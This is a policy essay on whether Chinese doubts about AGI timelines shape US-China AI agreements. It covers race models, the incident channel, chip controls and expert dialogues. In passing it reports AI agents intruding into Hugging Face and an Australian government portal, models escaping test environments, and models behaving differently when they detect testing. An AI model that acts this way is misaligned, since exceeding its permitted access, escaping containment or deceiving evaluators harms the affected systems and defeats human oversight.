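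The hotline is different because the government would give up almost nothing by agreeing to it. Even someone who puts the chance of AGI at 3 per cent should accept it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Sheehan applies similar reasoning to research. He thinks that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

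An agreement's length also matters, because *p* covers only the years when the agreement is in force. A five-year agreement signed now would cover 2029, when Zhang Yaqin expects AI to handle intellectual work, but would end long before 2045, Huang Tiejun's date for machines that can do anything people do. If both men accepted the numbers for a moderate prize, Zhang would probably sign and Huang might not. A 20-year agreement would cover both dates, but its burdens would also last longer. People who want to win over doubters may therefore do better with a long agreement that imposes few burdens at first than with a short, strict one.

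### Harm before AGI

The formula includes only harm from AGI, but many Chinese scientists worry about weaker systems. Let *b* be the benefit of preventing damage from these systems, such as automated cyberattacks. The government then signs if *p*(*D* − *G*) + *b* > *c*.

This small change reverses some of the results. If *b* is 5, the agreement with a moderate prize is worth signing even if AGI is impossible, because the other benefits alone exceed the cost of 4. The agreement with a large prize, which was never worth signing before, becomes worth signing as long as *p* is below 0.1. Doubt makes this second agreement possible, because a government that expects no AGI gets protection from today's dangers and doesn't think it is giving up a prize, while one that expects AGI soon refuses to sign.

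Some Chinese advocates of cooperation base their case on present dangers. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, wrote in September 2026 that it was remarkable for the two leading AI powers to have gone more than two years without an official dialogue. In the opening of *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she makes an argument that doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, citing the speed of AI development and the growing number of incidents involving advanced systems.

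Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, may have had a similar effect on governments. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in May 2026, suggests that the model made AI safety significantly more important in US-China relations. Singapore's cybersecurity agency had already told operators of critical infrastructure to reassess their defences. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to talk that May, which is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because they had several other reasons to want a successful summit.

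However, an agreement that is popular because of present dangers might not cover AGI. Two governments could share warnings about hacking for years without accepting any limit on training. The same agreement will provide the benefits in both *b* and *D* only if someone designs it to do so.

### What if the other side cheats?

So far the government has considered only its own costs and benefits, but what it gains by holding back depends on whether its rival does the same.

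*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this as a game between two countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or rush and neglect safety. Rushing improves a country's chance of being first, but AGI developed in a rush harms both. Suppose rushing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, and coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second. Rushing is then worth 20 points before counting the harm. If the shared harm is 10, both countries rush, although both would do better if neither did. If the harm is 30, each does better to hold back, provided it expects the other to do the same.

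In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their formula gives this result, which seems to favour the doubters, only under certain conditions.

Suppose rushing is worth 20, the shared harm is 10, and careful development earns 2 points more per round than rushing. If countries stick to their choices, cooperation is stable only when the chance of AGI in each round is below one in six. If the harm is instead 30 and rushing earns 2 points more per round, perhaps because customers pay for the newest models, cooperation is stable only when that chance is above one in six. In this second case, the countries hold back because they fear AGI, and if they stopped expecting it, they would rush for the profit. This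 more elaborate model therefore leads to the same conclusion about timelines as the simple one.

It also shows why Yu's confidence in catching up matters. If China can copy an American breakthrough within weeks, coming second is nearly as good as coming first, and China gains very little by rushing. Export controls and secrecy in American labs would weaken that confidence and might give Beijing more reason to race.

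RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a bleaker conclusion from a similar starting point. Cooperation brings the fastest economic growth in the paper's basic game, but the countries' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. Games like these can show which assumptions lead to which results, but they can't establish which assumptions Xi or Trump would accept.

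Secret cheating makes agreements even harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country considering breaking an agreement has to weigh better odds of winning the race against a higher risk of catastrophe. If its rival would notice immediately and start racing too, it would gain little by breaking the agreement.

Gan calculates how much warning countries would have if one of them secretly broke a pause. In his main example, the country in second place is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project launched after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up, which leaves less time to detect it and respond. The warning time falls below 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on an agreement with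 enough monitoring to deter cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, but Plan A needs a five-year pause. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. The problem gets worse as the countries become more equal. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

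These figures depend on invented national payoffs and on forecasts borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so their exact values mean very little. The general point still matters for doubters, because a government may sign easily while it doubts AGI but be tempted to cheat once it no longer does. Gan's example begins when AI can already automate the engineering side of AI research, and by then few governments would still consider AGI remote.

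### Whose beliefs matter?

"Beijing" and "China" are shorthand for many decision-makers. ChinaTalk says that asking whether China is racing to AGI "assumes a monolith where none exists", and the same is true of asking whether China would sign an agreement. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output. His company might see AGI as a huge commercial opportunity, while an official in charge of AI Plus might see it as a distraction. The security ministry may worry mainly about American hacking. A treaty would have to survive bargaining among all of them.

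One person can rate both *D* and *G* highly, as Gao Wen seems to. He has written about the security risks of AGI. According to ChinaTalk, he also wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and described AI as the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Even if we knew when he expects AGI, we could not tell from that which he considers larger.

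Leaders may ignore the scientists anyway. In *AI 2027*, Party hawks change the General Secretary's mind. This is plausible, since a leader who hears scientists disagree about AGI can pick the advice that suits his other plans. Official policy might hardly change if most Chinese scientists brought their forecasts forward by ten years, but it might change within weeks of an alarming intelligence report about an American lab.

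Each government also reacts to what it thinks the other believes. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. His reason was a prediction about Beijing, and it would apply whether AGI was three years away or thirty. If the prediction is wrong, the two countries could fail to agree on a pause that both would have accepted.

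Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are mistaken. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it might attack first. In a milder version of this argument, Sheehan says that leaders without information about each other's testing and safeguards will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win.

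China's doubts about AGI therefore ease the race only if Americans know about them and believe them, which Beijing's reticence makes difficult. American behaviour could also weaken those doubts. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but isn't its main goal, and that building AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. Yet it advises the US government to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. A Chinese official who read this advice could reasonably conclude that AGI was worth more than Beijing had assumed.

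### Will beliefs converge?

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is one of the few to discuss how experts in the two countries might come to agree. It is mainly about how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke imagines China and the NATO countries capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

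Any member could leave because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. This exit would make it easier for a doubtful government to join, but it would also make the agreement less reassuring to a frightened one, because its rival could be racing again four months after giving notice.

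Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge "as risks become more apparent", and thinks dialogue between experts would speed this up. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face gives this some support, because it worried people in both countries. But a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed the intrusion partly on Washington's lax regulation, which suggests that two governments could learn from the same accident that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whose AI is the problem.

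A shared belief could also make cooperation harder if both countries became convinced that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate the other, because they would then race harder. Finke largely avoids this possibility by assuming that the members of an agreement would already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He points out that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement making that comparison, and argues that governments willing to negotiate would probably share their concern. The assumption is reasonable for a paper about how an agreement should end, but it leaves out the governments that are hardest to persuade to join.

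To begin building a consensus, Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what they think the risks are and which methods would best address each one. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey might reveal unexpected agreement across borders. His proposal doesn't include questions about when people expect AGI or what they think a country would gain by building it first. Both would be easy to add. Researchers could use the first to learn whether Chinese experts expect AGI later than Americans do, but they would need the second to tell whether expecting AGI sooner would make those experts want a treaty or a race.

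## What have China and the United States agreed, and why not more?

By December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to discuss AI's risks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to people. They had not agreed to any limits on training AI or letting it improve itself. Chinese doubt about AGI could explain why, but so could American chip controls, accusations of theft and the difficulty of checking what the other side is doing.

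### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them. They promised to identify shared risks, study them and develop their own policies in response, but they did not promise to test models, report accidents or stop projects.

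That same month the American and Chinese governments recognised the need for formal talks of their own, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Part of the trouble was that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to regard the meeting partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

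In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, calls the Lima agreement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

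The Lima statement covers less than it seems to. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian points out that AI can enter a nuclear system at many points besides the decision to launch. Suppose a program misreads satellite data and sends a president a false warning of incoming missiles. The president still makes the decision, so nobody has broken the agreement. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar writing in the same collection, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would divide the process into steps and look for red lines that both countries could accept.

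The Geneva channel didn't outlast the Biden administration. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides spoke of continuing to cooperate on AI but didn't set up a replacement for the channel.

### How firm was the Beijing agreement?

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that during the summit the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, promised that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust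 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

Most likely, the leaders agreed to talk and left the dates, participants and agenda for later. Two months later, the governments had announced few details. The commitments that the White House and the Chinese government published in September don't include Bessent's protocol.

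On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Before the meeting, the analyst Paul Triolo expected it to produce only some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Afterwards Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he told CNBC he wanted the two countries to share an understanding of the main risks, including agents that run out of control.

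China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One clear advantage of using that mechanism is that Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders, which the officials in Geneva mostly lacked. But they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so either side can hold up progress on safety until it gets a concession on trade.

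### Two texts from Washington

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the White House and China's State Council published separate lists of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two lists side by side.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
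| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts make the same commitments, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump has given the technology because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". This badly misleads anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence, because in White House documents the term includes ordinary chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

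The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not evidence that either government expects AI to far exceed the best humans. Trump had recently dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Future readers could easily mistake the name for a forecast, as foreigners now do with the term 通用人工智能.

Both texts leave out most of what a working alert system needs. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

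### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

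The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, in words close to those of his July speech. Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more precise than it was. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the military pledge is weaker than the Lima statement.

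The dialogue's next round probably didn't take place in November, at least as a separate meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Bessent's interview after the summit nor the Chinese account mentions such an exchange. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion piece for Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

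By early December neither government appeared to have announced a round of the promised exchange on AI. China's Commerce Ministry had disclosed the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, within six days (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials may still have discussed AI quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

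### Which measures need AGI to be near?

A minister who was certain that AGI was 40 years away would still find only some of these measures worth adopting.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Worth it to the minister? |
|---|---|---|
| Study shared risks | Agreed at Bletchley, 2023 | Yes |
| People decide on nuclear use | Agreed in Lima, 2024 | Yes |
| Regular official dialogue | Agreed in 2026; one meeting confirmed | Yes |
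| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; no public rules | Yes |
| People in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent; not confirmed | Yes |
| Protocol against non-state actors | Announced by Bessent in May; no text | Yes |
| Duties for developers before release | Proposed | Yes, if the tests cover present dangers |
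| Human approval before AI improves itself | Proposed by scientists | Yes, if approval is easy to get |
| Halt to AI improving itself | Proposed in stricter plans | No |
| Cap on computing power for training | Proposed | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Only as a promise without inspections |

An incident channel would be useful even if AI never became more capable than it is today. AI agents already break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and a government under attack needs to know whether the attack comes from a foreign military or from a company's experiment that got out of control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that malfunctions may increasingly look like hostile acts.

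Exchanging test methods also makes sense on any AGI timeline, because models from both countries have already escaped from test environments. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two sides compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and ways of building isolated environments that models cannot escape. He hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

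A cap on training fails the test because it would burden companies immediately, while the minister expects no disaster for decades. Stopping hackers may not justify a cap either, because a government can do much of that in a less burdensome way by controlling who gets access to a dangerous model after training.

Some limits on AI self-improvement would be easier to agree on than others. Zhipu could probably accept the scientists' 2024 red line, which requires explicit human approval for self-improvement. A complete ban would prevent the company from carrying out its plans, and few governments would impose one unless they thought the process might soon produce something they couldn't control.

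Every commitment that China and the United States have made would be worthwhile to the minister, and they have adopted none of the measures that depend on AGI being near. Doubt about timelines could explain this pattern, but so could distrust. The commitments are also the least demanding on the list. None of them requires either country to admit inspectors, give up chips or slow down a company, so a government that expected AGI in 2029 but distrusted its rival might have signed the same ones.

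### Chips and copied models

American export controls are the most visible source of friction. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Washington eased some of them around the May summit, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Earlier that month, a China Daily editorial had accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

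The complaint is partly rhetorical, since two countries can compete over chips and still warn each other about accidents. Bessent made the same point about the military agreement. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which fits Beijing's policy of favouring its own chipmakers. Curbs on rented computing may hurt more, because they close off a way to use foreign chips without importing them.

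The chip dispute, however, is a serious obstacle to limits on training. Inspectors checking a cap on computing power would need to know how many advanced chips China has and where they are. Washington could use the same information to find gaps in its export controls, so Beijing would have a good reason to refuse the inspections even if it wanted the cap.

On September 8th, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of theft through "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation groundless. The dispute hasn't prevented talks, since Bessent and He still met 12 days later. But it probably makes American labs less willing to describe their models and safety tests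 in detail to Chinese officials, who might pass on what they learn.

### Two fears of falling behind

According to Lim and Kok, Beijing claims to care about AI safety but opposes any rules that might keep China from closing the gap with the United States. If both countries stopped training larger models, the United States would still have the better ones. Beijing has also noticed that some of the loudest calls for restraint come from American companies that lead the field, and its media have accused them of fearmongering.

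That suspicion may weaken as Chinese models catch up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent lower than the best American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. A freeze would then leave Chinese models only slightly behind. But the United States would keep its advantage in computing power, and China may expect to take the lead if it is catching up this quickly.

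Officials in Washington fear that China will do so. Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and claimed that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead. By November he was calling that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in a September essay but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

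Trump and the Chinese media thus drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same warnings about AI, each seeing them as a trick to help the other's country. Even an agreement that its drafters considered perfectly balanced would have to overcome both suspicions.

Some supporters of dialogue unintentionally add to the mistrust. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks let the United States see China's successes and failures. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as asking how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That is a good argument to make to Congress, but it gives Chinese officials just as good a reason to say very little at the talks.

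### Checking promises and answering the phone

In October, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model for AI talks at this stage. He said that the United States and China see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead.

How much data negotiators need depends on what the countries promise. A cap on training would be difficult but possible to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. A limit on AI self-improvement would be harder to check, because the improvement happens inside a company's software. When Zhipu's agents tripled the speed of its serving system, an outside observer would have seen no change in the hardware. A promise to keep people in military decisions may be the hardest to verify, because no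 inspector can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

The incident channel needs no inspectors, and Sun told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require strategic trust either, since both countries only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He is right about setting up a channel, but using one is harder. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, although the two governments had direct lines.

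Companies usually learn of an AI incident before governments do, a difficulty that the Belgrade case didn't have. OpenAI took several days to admit its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, points out that the plan has no role for the private sector. Unless companies have to tell their own government quickly, officials could have nothing to report when the other side calls.

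In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun proposes filling in the details by naming the responsible departments and deciding which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, wants clear conditions for making contact. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start smaller, with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. His approach is easier to start, but a channel that carried only public information would be little help in the first hours of a crisis.

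### Talks outside government

Much of this thinking comes from unofficial, or Track 2, meetings between scholars and former officials. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, through the trade war, the pandemic and two changes of American president. They have also published three reports on terminology, which are useful because 通用人工智能 and *anquan* have many meanings.

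It is difficult to show that these meetings changed policy. In the Tsinghua collection of June 2026, Xiao Qian recommended better communication about major AI incidents, and three months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel. But Lim and Kok describe the notification system as an American proposal, and the idea was common in both countries. The unofficial talks probably helped by making the idea familiar on both sides before the leaders took it up.

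The collection also shows what well-connected Chinese scholars consider possible. Xiao and Sun propose talks on evaluation, incident channels, shared ways of grading risks and a wider agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun lists loss of control over advanced AI as a shared risk, but neither scholar suggests limiting training. They keep their proposals modest for political reasons, citing rivalry, weak trust and the problem of verification. A Chinese expert quoted in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" for similar reasons. None of them argues that limits can wait because AGI is far away.

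In his chapter in the same collection, Lu Chuanying cites AGI's uncertain arrival as a reason for China to spread its investment, not to delay an agreement. He also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", so he evidently reads the term 通用人工智能 in those documents as general-purpose AI.

China also has a multilateral project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which would have its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises access to AI for developing countries at least as much as safety. Zhou Bo similarly describes China's international work on AI as mostly open-source models, infrastructure and training for the Global South, all of which a government could support without any opinion on AGI.

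The organisation is unlikely to be where China and the United States agree limits on frontier AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States would also be wary of a body that China had designed and hosted. The organisation could still be useful for incidents that affect third countries. For example, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation in June 2026, a phone line between Beijing and Washington would not have helped Australia.

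### How much do timelines explain?

Even measures that don't depend on AGI are moving slowly, so doubt about AGI is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Two months after agreeing on an incident channel, the governments had published no rules for it, and an exchange on testing that both sides had reason to want remained unconfirmed. Mistrust, vague instructions and the trade agenda explain these delays much better than AGI forecasts do.

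Belief in early AGI is much more common in the United States, and it does seem to make some people there want an agreement. In September Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. But they didn't persuade the White House, and Amodei also warned about Chinese dominance. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety, though he had very little to lose by asking, while Trump rejected global rules.

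China's doubts that AGI is near probably matter most because they may have kept Beijing from demanding limits on AI training. A government that thought AGI might be three years away, and knew its rival had far more computing power, would have strong reasons to demand such limits or to race. Beijing has done neither in public, but the diplomatic record can't show whether that is because it doubts AGI is near or because it is confident it can catch up.

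Chinese leaders' beliefs about when AGI will arrive seem to limit how far an agreement could eventually go, but mistrust has kept the two countries well short of that limit. If the other obstacles disappeared and Chinese leaders still thought AGI was decades away, the two countries could probably agree on a working incident channel, regular exchanges on testing and perhaps common duties for developers before release, but not a cap on training. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2029 and nothing else changed, the chip controls, the accusations of theft and the problem of inspection would remain, and Beijing might decide to race.
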